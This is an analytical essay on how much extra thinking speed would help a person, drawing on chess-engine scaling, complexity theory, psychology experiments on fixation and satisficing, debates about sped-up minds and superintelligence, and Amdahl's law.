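| Openings | Starting from ten-second games | Starting from one-minute games |
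|---|---|---|
| One side has an advantage | 61 | 39 |
| Balanced | 41 | 21 |

In an older test, one version played 1,000 games against a copy of itself that had one-eighth as much time. It won 561 and lost five, a gain of 73 rating points per doubling of time.

Some of the decline comes from the way Elo works. Stockfish's developers explain in their FAQ that strong programs now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, so a better program wins few of them. A match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. The effect of extra time on the quality of the moves may therefore shrink more slowly than the rating gains do.

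#### Better programs and faster ones

We can avoid this problem by measuring how much extra time an old program needs to match a new one. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as long in one-minute games. The second figure is extrapolated, because the published results stop at eight times, where Stockfish 14 was still losing. The better method became more valuable as both programs got more time, as it did in the salesman example.

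The gap is much larger for older programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, with Stockfish 13. Stockfish needed to examine only 20,000 positions per move to play as well as Rebel did with 16 million, a factor of 800.

Hippke also ran Rebel on modern hardware, about 200 times as fast as a 1994 computer, and estimated that this raised its rating by 274 points, or 36 per doubling. At full speed, Stockfish was still about 941 points stronger. In 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and won none. At 36 points per doubling, even another million-fold speedup would add only about 715 points, and the gain per doubling would probably shrink. These estimates are rough because Hippke had to combine ratings from different lists.

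Braun found something similar with a network about a thirteenth the size of the original, trained on the same kind of games. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 2,873 points, slightly below the 2,925 that the full network reached with 1,000. A similar small network could do only about three times as many searches as the full one in the same time. More searching made the small network play much better, but a hundred times as many searches did not clearly make up for its less accurate evaluation of positions.

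#### What the better programs leave out

Modern programs search deeply because they skip most of the 35 or so moves in each position. Alpha-beta pruning skips some of them and still finds the same best move as a full search to the same depth. It works because a player who finds one reply that refutes a move doesn't need to examine the other replies to know that the move is bad. When a program examines the best moves first, pruning reduces the effective number of choices from 35 to about √35, or 5.9. A million-fold speedup then adds nearly eight plies instead of four.

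Stockfish goes further and discards moves that merely look bad. Its developers report that at a depth of 50 plies, Stockfish 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 moves per ply. If each further ply multiplied the work by 1.5, a million-fold speedup would add 34 plies. But the program risks discarding the right move, and it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a full search would have found at a much lower depth.

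*Chess AI* (2021) points out that a reported depth of 50 doesn't mean the program has considered every possible sequence of 50 moves, because it discards some moves along the way. Given infinite time, it would still find the best line, because it returns to those moves as the search gets deeper. A person who ignores unpromising ideas can also think much further ahead, but extra time corrects her mistakes only if she goes back to the ideas she ignored.

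More time also makes a small memory a greater handicap. Stockfish stores positions it has already analysed so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. *Useful data* reports that cutting this store from 64 megabytes to 1 weakened Stockfish by 48 points in one-minute games. In four-minute games, a 1-megabyte store weakened it by about 95 points compared with an ample one. An accelerated person whose memory stayed the same might similarly keep repeating work she had already done.

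### Is speed useless on the hardest problems?

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Some writers, including the technologist Ramez Naam, use it to argue that even an enormous increase in thinking power would achieve little. Naam was arguing against the idea that machine intelligence could suddenly explode, and his main example is chemistry. Computers have become trillions of times cheaper for the same power since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so quickly with their size. If each extra particle doubles the work, a computer that is a trillion times faster can simulate only about 40 more particles in the same time.

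The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that this argument depends on assuming that the problems people care about are as hard as the theory's worst cases, that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, and that small rewards never add up to much.

Complexity results usually describe the worst case for a method that must always find the exact answer. Real problems are often easier. Gwern notes that people have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, whereas the salesman with Held and Karp's method and a million-fold speedup reached 38. In another case, a program solved a planning problem with nearly 20 million true-or-false variables in 14.5 seconds. It never had to undo a choice, although there were about 2 to the power of 20 million ways to set the variables. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has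 no practical bearing on what people or machines can do, because its results mainly concern fully general methods applied to ever larger problems.

People can also settle for an answer that is nearly right. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, a difference that would matter little to a delivery company. Chemists likewise use approximations when the exact physics is too hard to compute.

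A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI* replied that complexity is still a decent guide to how hard a problem is. Sorting a list is easy both in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. The reader suggested looking at the average amount of computation needed to find an approximate answer, instead of the worst-case amount needed to find an exact one. This seems a fairer test of what a faster thinker could do, though theorists often know much less about the average case.

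For some problems, a nearly right answer is worthless. A secret key with one wrong digit, for example, won't decrypt the message. If a codebreaker has time to try every key of 40 binary digits, a million-fold speedup lets her try every key of about 60. That is still far too few to search for a 128-digit key, so she needs a flaw in the code or a copy of the key.

Gwern's best examples of exact and approximate solutions also depend on clever methods more than on speed. Nobody could have found the route through 1.9 million cities by trying orderings a million times faster. The examples show that a problem can be far easier than its worst case, but a faster thinker benefits only if she already knows a good method or can invent one. More subjective time gives her more chances to invent one, which the arithmetic for a fixed method doesn't include.

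Gwern's other main reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. A runner needs to win by only a fraction of a second, and a delivery company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% may have a large advantage over rivals whose profits are only a few percent of revenue. Small advantages also accumulate. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016, against a peak of 2,882 for the world champion Magnus Carlsen. That lead gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If this were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time, even though neither player comes close to searching all of chess.

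An advantage over rivals is less useful when a problem has a fixed standard of success. A mathematician may search four steps deeper than any of her colleagues, but if the proof lies ten steps deeper than they can search, she will not find it either.

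## Why do people miss better answers even when they have time?

People seldom work through every candidate until time runs out, as a codebreaker with a list of keys can. They may stop with time left over because the right answer never occurs to them, or because they decide they have finished before they reach it.

### When the old method still works

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out exact amounts of water using three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

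Luchins first set five water-jar problems that could all be solved by the same method. The next two could be solved by that method or a shorter one. For example, to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, people could fill the 49-unit jar and pour off 23, 3 and 3 again, or just fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Over 80% of people kept using the longer method. Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, such as getting 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. On this problem, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five problems.

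Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. A familiar idea comes to mind and stops people from thinking of better ones. Luchins's volunteers had picked up their habit in a few minutes. Experts have thousands of hours of practice, which might make them either more rigid or more flexible. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested this with chess players in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008).

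Researchers showed 34 strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. Every player quickly saw a smothered mate, a famous five-move finish in which a queen sacrifice leaves the opponent's king trapped by its own pieces. The position also contained a less familiar win in three moves. Players who missed it then saw a second version, in which the researchers had moved one bishop so that only the three-move win worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only the second version.

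| Players | Average rating | Found the short win beside the familiar one | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2,554 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 2,443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2,305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 2,129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1,895 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1,677 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 1,506 | – | 0% |

Masters did about as well with the familiar win on the board as Class B players did without it. Across the skill levels, the distraction lowered performance by roughly 600 rating points, or three standard deviations. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% against that opponent. Each group had only 6 to 11 players, so the estimate is rough, but a second experiment with different experts and four other problems found a similar gap.

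Other experts overestimated how many players would find the shorter win. Bilalić and colleagues showed both wins to 12 strong players, who predicted on average that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

All the players looked for something better after they saw the smothered mate. Those who failed gave up after eight or nine seconds, about as long as successful players took to find the short win. Candidate Masters needed an average of 120 seconds to find it in the second version, where nothing distracted them. The players who failed had stopped far too early, but this experiment alone doesn't show whether two more minutes would have helped.

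### Where the players were looking

In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe a follow-up that recorded the eye movements of a new group of Candidate Masters. None of those who saw the version with two wins found the shorter one. They said they were looking for it, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares and pieces involved in the longer win, a smothered mate.

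Bilalić and colleagues think that a familiar idea draws a chess player's attention to whatever is relevant to it. She then sees more evidence that the idea is good and little that might suggest another, while believing she is searching with an open mind. If so, extra time helps less than it seems to, because she spends it on the same part of the board.

The first idea also had a lasting effect. When the smothered mate was no longer possible, players who had already seen the version with two wins took 78 seconds to find the short win, compared with 37 seconds for comparable players who had never seen the smothered mate.

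People are most likely to miss a better answer when their first one is nearly right, because a visible flaw makes an answer easier to abandon. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) used positions in which the familiar move was sometimes good but not the best, and sometimes a blunder. When it was a blunder, all the experts avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) found the same kind of interference outside chess. People were worse at solving anagrams when three of the letters already spelled a familiar word.

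A player can also think of the right move and wrongly dismiss it. In the third experiment in *Inflexibility of experts*, 12 specialists in one opening saw a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a bishop's placement ruled it out. In a third position the bishop was still there, but a knight had moved and the plan worked again. Only four players, all grandmasters, chose it within the ten minutes allowed. Most of the others mentioned the plan and rejected it. The best players also rejected it at first, but they didn't like the alternatives and reconsidered it.

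In the first experiment, grandmasters found the short win about seven seconds after they began looking for it, so they didn't escape fixation by searching for longer. Bilalić and colleagues attribute their success to richer knowledge, which brings the less familiar pattern to mind more easily. A Candidate Master at k = 1,000 would know no more than before. If he still gave up after eight subjective seconds, he would miss the same win after eight thousandths of a second of clock time.

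### Nine dots and four lines

The best-known example of people failing to think of an answer is a puzzle with nine dots in a square, three rows of three. The task is to draw four straight lines through all the dots without lifting the pen. In one solution, the first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to a point beyond the last dot. The second runs diagonally down through the right-hand dot of the middle row and the middle dot of the bottom row, then past the square to a point below the left column. The third goes up the left column to the top left dot, and the fourth runs from there through the centre to the bottom right.

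In the nine-dot puzzle, which asks for four connected straight lines through all nine dots, most people change direction only at dots, and no solution of that kind exists. With 9 starting dots and 8 possible endpoints for each line, there are 9 × 8⁴ = 36,864 such drawings. Someone who spent ten seconds on each could try them all in about 102 hours. Someone thinking 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) could do it in about six minutes of clock time, if she could picture the drawings in her head, but she still wouldn't find a solution.

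In most experiments, almost nobody solves the puzzle in the few minutes available. Extra attempts don't help much either. When Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba (1981) allowed up to 20, hardly anyone succeeded without help. Partway through, they told some people that the lines had to go outside the square, but only about a fifth to a quarter of these people then found the answer. More detailed hints, such as showing part of the solution, worked better.

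Weisberg and Alba concluded that fixation on the square formed by the dots can't fully explain why people fail the nine-dot problem, since most failed even after learning that they could draw outside it. Drawing outside the square allows a huge number of new solutions to try, and the hint doesn't show where to turn. James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle (2001) proposed that people also fail because they choose each line to cover as many remaining dots as possible. Their first lines seem to make good progress, so they don't notice until late that the approach is failing. A person who planned further ahead would notice sooner and have more reason to try something unusual.

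Extra time could help a thinker who searches systematically. She could prove to herself that turning only on dots never works, and then ask what else the rules allow. People in these experiments had neither the time nor the patience for that, though someone with a hundred spare hours would at least have the time.

### Good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually can't examine every option, so they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. He called this satisficing. Satisficing is often sensible. Bilalić and colleagues point out that looking for another solution seems inefficient when a person already has an adequate one, and that the best solution may be out of reach in complicated situations.

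Whether a faster thinker would search for longer depends on what makes her stop. For example, a novelist might think up titles one at a time, with their quality spread evenly between 0 and 100. If she accepts the first title that scores at least 80, one title in five is good enough, so she considers five on average and ends up with one that scores about 90.

She can work out the best standard if she knows what each extra title costs her. The next title beats a with probability (100 − a)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − a)/2 on average. So the expected gain from one more title is (100 − a)²/200. If each title costs her c points' worth of time and trouble, she should set the gain equal to the cost, which gives

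a = 100 − √(200c)

With c = 2, the best standard is 80. If c reflects only the delay to her book, thinking 100 times faster (k = 100) cuts c to 0.02 and raises the best standard to 98. She then considers 50 titles instead of five and finishes with a score of about 99, in a tenth of the clock time. So even a satisficer who calculates perfectly would do only ten times as much thinking at 100 times the speed.

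But if boredom stops her, speed may change nothing. She experiences it in subjective time, so the fifth title is as tedious as ever and c is still 2. Simon thought people raise their standards when good options come easily and lower them when they don't. That would help the novelist only if she noticed that each title took less clock time and decided to raise her standards.

### Welcome and unwelcome conclusions

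How readily people stop searching can also depend on whether they like the answer. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to detect an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who believed they had the deficiency waited longer to accept that the test was complete, and more of them tested themselves again.

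Extra scrutiny can be useful. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (2002) gave people the card problem that the Nairobi students had found hard, but for some of them the rule implied that they would die early. These people were much better at choosing the cards that could disprove it. The chance to win a month's income hadn't helped the Nairobi students with the abstract version. People seem to look for counterexamples when they want a rule to be false, but not when they want a prize.

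People tend to examine unwelcome conclusions more closely than welcome ones. Suppose each hour of scrutiny has a 10% chance of turning up an apparent flaw in a sound argument. Someone who checks a sound argument for one hour because she likes its conclusion will wrongly reject it 10% of the time. If she dislikes the conclusion and spends up to 20 hours looking for a flaw, she will wrongly reject the argument 88% of the time. An accelerated person with the same habits has many more hours to look for flaws in conclusions she dislikes, but may still spend only one hour checking a conclusion she likes.

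Taking longer to check a result isn't always a sign of bias. A healthy student has good reason to doubt a surprising test result, and a doctor would check it again too. But checking unwelcome results more than welcome ones, as Ditto and Lopez's participants did, is harder to defend as a general policy, because a false all-clear can be as dangerous as a false alarm.

### Grandmasters with more time

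Chess gives some idea of how far these habits limit the value of thinking time, because the same players compete under different time limits and a program can grade their moves. In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' slow games, averaging about three minutes per move, with their rapid games, averaging less than 30 seconds. They counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that they found 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones.

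Roughly six times as much thinking removed about 27% of the blunders. If every further sixfold increase removed the same share, a player at k = 1,000 would make about 1.5 blunders per 1,000 moves instead of 5. Two time limits are far too few to establish such a trend, but they do show that even the best players can benefit from more time.

Chabris and Hearst took the difference as evidence that looking ahead matters more in expert chess than some psychologists had claimed. Gobet replied that a sixfold cut in time should harm play much more if search were the main source of skill, and that the small loss suggests players rely mostly on recognising patterns. But chess programs find their moves by search, and they also gain less and less from each increase in it, which weakens his argument. His objection to counting blunders is stronger. The count misses the small errors that lose many games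 between strong players, and one blunder may lead to another in the same game.

The blunder count also depends on the chess program used to check the games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, rechecked the same rapid games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They didn't recheck the slow games. They found 5.84 per 1,000 in rapid games from 2002–2007, a fall of 19%, although players had no more time to think. They suggest players had adapted to the shorter time limits that tournaments introduced from 2000, but the later players also had higher ratings.

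Other studies found that players keep most of their strength when they have little time. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, by Gobet and Simon, found that Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his tournament level when he faced several strong opponents at once. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Bruce Burns found that results in blitz chess, with five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. Because that figure reflects players' strength relative to each other, everyone might play far better with more time and still finish in the same order.

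#### First moves and final moves

A more direct test is to compare a player's first idea with her final choice in the same position. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) did this in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*. They used tactical problems that had a clear best move and graded both choices with a program. Experts and weaker players both chose significantly better moves after deliberation, on easy and hard problems.

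Moxley and colleagues' results seem to contradict the fixation experiments because the positions were different. Bilalić and colleagues chose problems with an attractive second-best answer that worked well enough that nothing prompted players to drop it. Deliberation can correct a first idea when a few moves of calculation will expose its flaw. Ordinary games contain both kinds of position, so Moxley and colleagues' results are the better guide to whether more thought usually helps, and the fixation experiments show where it fails.

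Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied planning in a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. They fitted a computer model of search to people's moves to estimate how far ahead each person planned. People planned further ahead as they gained experience, and less far under time pressure. Speeding up a novice's thinking would presumably relieve the time pressure, but she could gain experience only by playing, and her opponents would move no faster than before.

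#### Why the slow moves are often worse

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports that, across more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 professional games, faster decisions tended to be better.

This doesn't mean that the players should have hurried, because they choose how long to think and take longest when they can't see what to do. In the drift-diffusion model, weak evidence makes a decision both slower and less reliable, so slow decisions are worse on average even if every extra second improves them. Researchers can use a program to estimate how difficult a position is and adjust for that, but a position may be hard for one player for reasons that no program measures. Researchers would need to assign thinking time at random to measure its effect, which doesn't happen in tournament games.

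Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) tried to separate the effects of difficulty, skill and time on errors in several million recorded chess games. For some of the analysis, they used positions with so few pieces that a database lists the result of perfect play, so they didn't have to rely on a program's estimate. They measured difficulty by the share of available moves that were blunders. Collins explains in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that this measure could predict errors better than either the player's skill or the available time, and that time mattered mainly when it fell below ten seconds. These results suggest that easing extreme time pressure helps, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of an extra hour, which few of the players had.

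### Breaks, forgetting and luck

People who are stuck on a problem often put it aside and find the answer later. Someone with years of subjective time could take many breaks, so perhaps fixation would only delay her.

Psychologists call the benefit of taking a break from a problem "incubation". Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies and found that breaks improved performance by about 0.3 standard deviations. Breaks helped more with tasks that require many different ideas than with insight puzzles. They also helped more when people had worked on the problem longer before the break, and less when people did something demanding during it.

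Taking a break may help because people forget what misled them. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people word puzzles, some with misleading clues. A break helped mainly those who had seen the clues, and they remembered the clues less well afterward. But a clue seen a few minutes ago is much easier to forget than a method used for 20 years. A Candidate Master would still see the smothered mate first after a month away from chess.

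We also can't assume that the gains from breaks add up. In most of these experiments people took one break lasting minutes, and nobody has measured the effect of a thousandth break. Eliaz Segal (2004) found that a longer break helped no more than a short one, which suggests that people benefited from returning to the problem afresh, not from unconscious work during the break. If so, many short breaks would be better than one long one, provided people came back fresh each time.

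Repeated attempts could eventually produce the right idea by chance. If it has a one in a thousand chance of coming to mind on each fresh attempt, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of thinking of it, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99%. Speed can therefore overcome fixation that only makes the right idea unlikely. It can't help when the idea depends on something she has never learned, because the chance is then zero, and it helps little if each failed attempt makes the old idea more familiar. She must also recognise the right idea, which the opening specialists failed to do when they thought of the winning plan and rejected it.

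Some breaks from a problem help because a chance remark or an unrelated book can supply the missing idea. But at k = 1,000, a three-day break lasts a little over four minutes by the clock, and she may not hear from anyone in that time. She can still reread the books on her shelf, but she has to choose which one to open.

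## What would many extra lifetimes of thought change?

A working life contains roughly 80,000 hours. A person thinking 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) would get through that many in 80 hours of clock time, so she could fit more than a hundred careers into a year. Optimists think this would let anybody match a genius, while pessimists expect her to produce only more of the same kind of work she would have done anyway.

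### Running a genius by hand

Bostrom (1997) put forward an extreme version of the optimistic view in *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list. He argued that a sped-up person could be superintelligent, and that even sped-up poodles could perform like geniuses if somebody gave them the right program.

The argument relies on an imaginary machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine reads one symbol on a long paper tape, looks it up in a short table of rules, writes a symbol in its place, moves one square left or right, and repeats. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other if the tape also carries a description of the machine it should imitate. Bostrom reasons from there in four steps:

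1. Any person of normal intelligence can do what the universal machine does, given enough scrap paper, time and patience.
2. A Turing machine can compute whatever a brain does. (Bostrom assumes this, and sets aside Roger Penrose's argument that it is false.)
3. A Turing machine can also compute whatever a finite superintelligence does.
4. So a person who follows the right program, and follows it fast enough, produces everything that the superintelligence would have produced.

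The person doing this need not be clever, as Bostrom illustrates with a thought experiment about poodles. He imagines training twenty of them to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, then copying their brains into an enormous computer. The simulated dogs run up and down a virtual tape and carry out the instructions written beside it. A bored dog makes mistakes, but the twenty dogs don't all get bored at the same moment, so the majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program they run could simulate a human genius, one brain state after another.

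A speedup of a million (k = 1,000,000) would not be nearly enough to simulate the genius's brain by hand. Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. At one operation a second, working out one second of the genius's thought would take about 32 million years, which the speedup would cut to 32 years of clock time. Writing down one number for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, at 500 numbers to a page, would also take about 200 billion pages.

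In reply, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) raised a more basic objection, that Bostrom had assumed a superintelligent program at the start, when the interesting question was how hard it would be to create one. He also denied that the dogs would be superintelligent, since they would be simulating some other mind. A clerk who works through a chess program by hand likewise plays well without becoming a good chess player. Finney wanted to know what a person would achieve if she thought a million times faster with her own powers of reasoning.

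Bostrom conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent. But he thought the program might be easy to find, because a universal intelligence algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope and a smart person might discover one in a few months or even an afternoon. He suggested that nobody had found one because it would be too inefficient to be useful. He answered yes to Finney's question about the million-fold speedup, provided the person was motivated and somebody had taught her such an algorithm.

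Hutter later came close to what Bostrom had in mind when, in 2000, he defined AIXI, an ideal agent that can be described in one line. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the best expected result. No computer can run it exactly. A version with limits on running time and program length still has to try every program up to that length. The number of programs doubles with each extra binary digit, so a million-fold speedup lets it search programs only about 20 digits longer. AIXI is therefore a simple recipe for intelligence on paper, but a person who knew it would gain almost nothing from following it.

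Finney had also asked the list's members what they would do with an infinitely fast computer and unlimited memory. The few who replied thought that a programmer could produce a superintelligent program within days. Finney couldn't see how anyone would begin. One idea was to fill a simulated world with simple programs that compete to reproduce, and let intelligence evolve. Even with infinite speed, someone would still have to recognise the answer, and Finney expected a huge tangle that would take years to understand, in which human-level minds might be talking to each other unnoticed.

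### Universal explainers and fast dogs

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can understand, and that they need no special program from outside. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that people's only hardware limits are speed and memory, and that technology can add to both. A LessWrong post, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, quotes his answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains are merely too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries, and he quotes Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it.

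If Deutsch is right, the accelerated person with a large supply of paper has all the hardware she needs. But his claim is about what she could eventually understand, not how long that would take. It also relies on the analogy with computers. A universal computer runs programs that somebody else supplies, whereas a person who explains something new has to think of the explanation.

A commenter on the LessWrong post distinguishes calculation from understanding. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably work out a certain value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write the number down in a real notebook. He might still have no idea what to make of the result. Conversely, a mathematician can understand why the number must be finite without calculating any of it.

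The best-known statement of the pessimistic view comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, lived at very high speed, would add up to any human insight, and he plainly thought it would not.

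Vinge saw some value in speed. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times slower than she does, and had little doubt that she would find a way out over some years of her own time. Ordinary people can solve a problem like escape if they have long enough to watch, plan and wait for a chance.

The dog analogy is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary person differs from Einstein less than a dog differs from either. Many people can learn general relativity once somebody explains it, and no dog can. In later replies to his critics, Vinge reported Hanson's view that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in outline, though perhaps slowly. Vinge's intuition was against this view, but he admitted he had no decisive argument.

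Finney held that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard she thought. To test this, he proposed giving an average person unlimited time to solve hard problems from the Mensa intelligence tests, though he worried about cheating. Such a test would tell us something, but Mensa puzzles have a clear question and a guaranteed answer, which someone searching for a new theory of gravity doesn't have.

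Even Einstein needed years, a hint from somebody else, and a second look at an idea he had rejected to work out general relativity. He began thinking about gravity and acceleration in 1907. By 1912 he was stuck for lack of mathematics, and his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the previous century. Einstein's notebook from that winter contains equations very close to the right ones, but he rejected them and took three years to come back to them. He had his final equations in November 1915. An average person with ten thousand years could learn the same geometry, but it would be hard for her to know that she should, and most people with that much time wouldn't spend it on gravity.

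Bostrom and Deutsch make a good case that an ordinary person with enough time and paper could think any thought. Vinge and Finney ask which thoughts she would actually have. She can carry out any program she is given, but to find one herself, she has to search with the ideas and habits she already has.

### Work that outlasts a career

Some problems are too long for even the most able person to finish in a lifetime. The classification of finite simple groups is the standard example in mathematics. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers don't break down into smaller factors. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

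The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred journal articles by about 100 authors, mostly published between 1955 and 2004. Daniel Gorenstein, who had set out a plan for the whole proof in 1972, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. He mistakenly believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with one large class, the quasithin groups, but Mason's manuscript of about 800 pages was unfinished and was never published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages, and Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon closed a much smaller one in 2008.

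Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had meanwhile started writing a shorter and more orderly proof. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023, with more to come. Stephen Ornes reported in *Scientific American* in 2015 that the few people who understood the proof were ageing and wanted to write it down while they still could.

The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that careers are getting shorter relative to what people must learn. Each generation inherits more knowledge, so newcomers study for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. He calls this the burden of knowledge, and found all three trends among inventors with American patents. Among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, the average age at which they made their major achievement rose by about six years over the 20th century. By the end of the century, they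 began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than at its start, and didn't make up for it by producing more when they were older.

A calculation shows why a long life would matter. Suppose a specialist has 45 years between leaving school and retiring, a field takes 25 years to master, and a problem needs another 200 years of work from someone who has mastered the field. The table compares specialists who work one after another with one person who lives long enough to do all the work.

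| Years to master the field | Productive years per specialist | Specialists needed | Total years, specialists | Total years, one long-lived person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 225 | 205 |
| 25 | 20 | 10 | 450 | 225 |
| 35 | 10 | 20 | 900 | 235 |
| 45 | 0 | – | Never | 245 |

At k = 1,000, the long-lived person would finish any of these in about three months. In the last row, no specialist ever reaches new work. Real specialists avoid this by dividing the field so that nobody has to master all of it, which works as long as the problem can be divided too.

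Some important discoveries connect two parts of a subject. In 1978 John McKay, who worked on finite groups, came across the number 196,884 in a formula from number theory. He knew that 196,883 is an important number in the description of the Monster, and wondered whether the near-match was more than chance. The two numbers did turn out to be related, and the link has since become a subject of its own. Someone who had mastered both fields and fifty others could notice many such matches.

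She would also know which of her own manuscripts she had finished, so a misunderstanding like the one over the quasithin groups would be much less likely than it is between colleagues. She might still make that mistake if she had to consult notes from 400 years earlier.

If one person works alone in a field for a thousand subjective years, no newcomers arrive to help her. Newcomers reread old arguments and can spot mistakes that others missed, as Heawood did with Kempe's proof. They also drop subjects that their elders would have kept pursuing. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a leading life scientist died early, the scientist's collaborators published less in that part of the field, while outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different literature and wrote an unusually large share of the papers that later became highly cited.

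### The part of a project that isn't thinking

Most projects also involve waiting, building, measuring or talking to people, and none of that goes any faster when one person's thinking does. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967. If a share f of a project's time is thought, and thought becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

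1/((1 − f) + f/k)

The 1 − f is the part that takes as long as before, and f/k is what remains of the thinking.

| Share of the project that is thought | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 999 |

If 90% of a ten-year project is thought, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only 9.9 times as fast. The nine years of thinking shrink to about three days, but the rest of the project still takes a year. Making thought another thousand times faster would save only about three more days.

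But the formula assumes that the other work stays the same. During that year, the thinker has a thousand subjective years. If she spends some of them finding a way to halve that work, the project takes six months and three days, and the overall speedup rises from 9.9 to 19.6. Using the thousand years to plan could well be worth more than speeding up the thinking in the original schedule.

### A year in a day

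Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* also explores what people could do with extra time but no contact with the world. It borrows a room from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*, where two people can live through a full year while one day passes outside, a speedup of 365. Gwern ignores the two-person limit, asks who would use such a room, and finds surprisingly few people who would.

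The occupants can't leave early, send a message or receive a parcel. They have to bring a year's food and a doctor. A researcher whose hard drive fails on the second day, or who needs one figure from a paper's author, may have to wait the rest of the year. With nobody there to tell him his approach is mad, he can easily waste months on it or reinvent something standard in another field. A group of colleagues would help, but groups also persuade themselves of mistaken ideas.

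The occupants also age, so someone who emerges a few weeks later with several doctorates has spent the best years of her life in a cell. If the accelerated person's body aged in subjective time, she would age 50 years in 18 days at k = 1,000, and in 26 minutes at k = 1,000,000.

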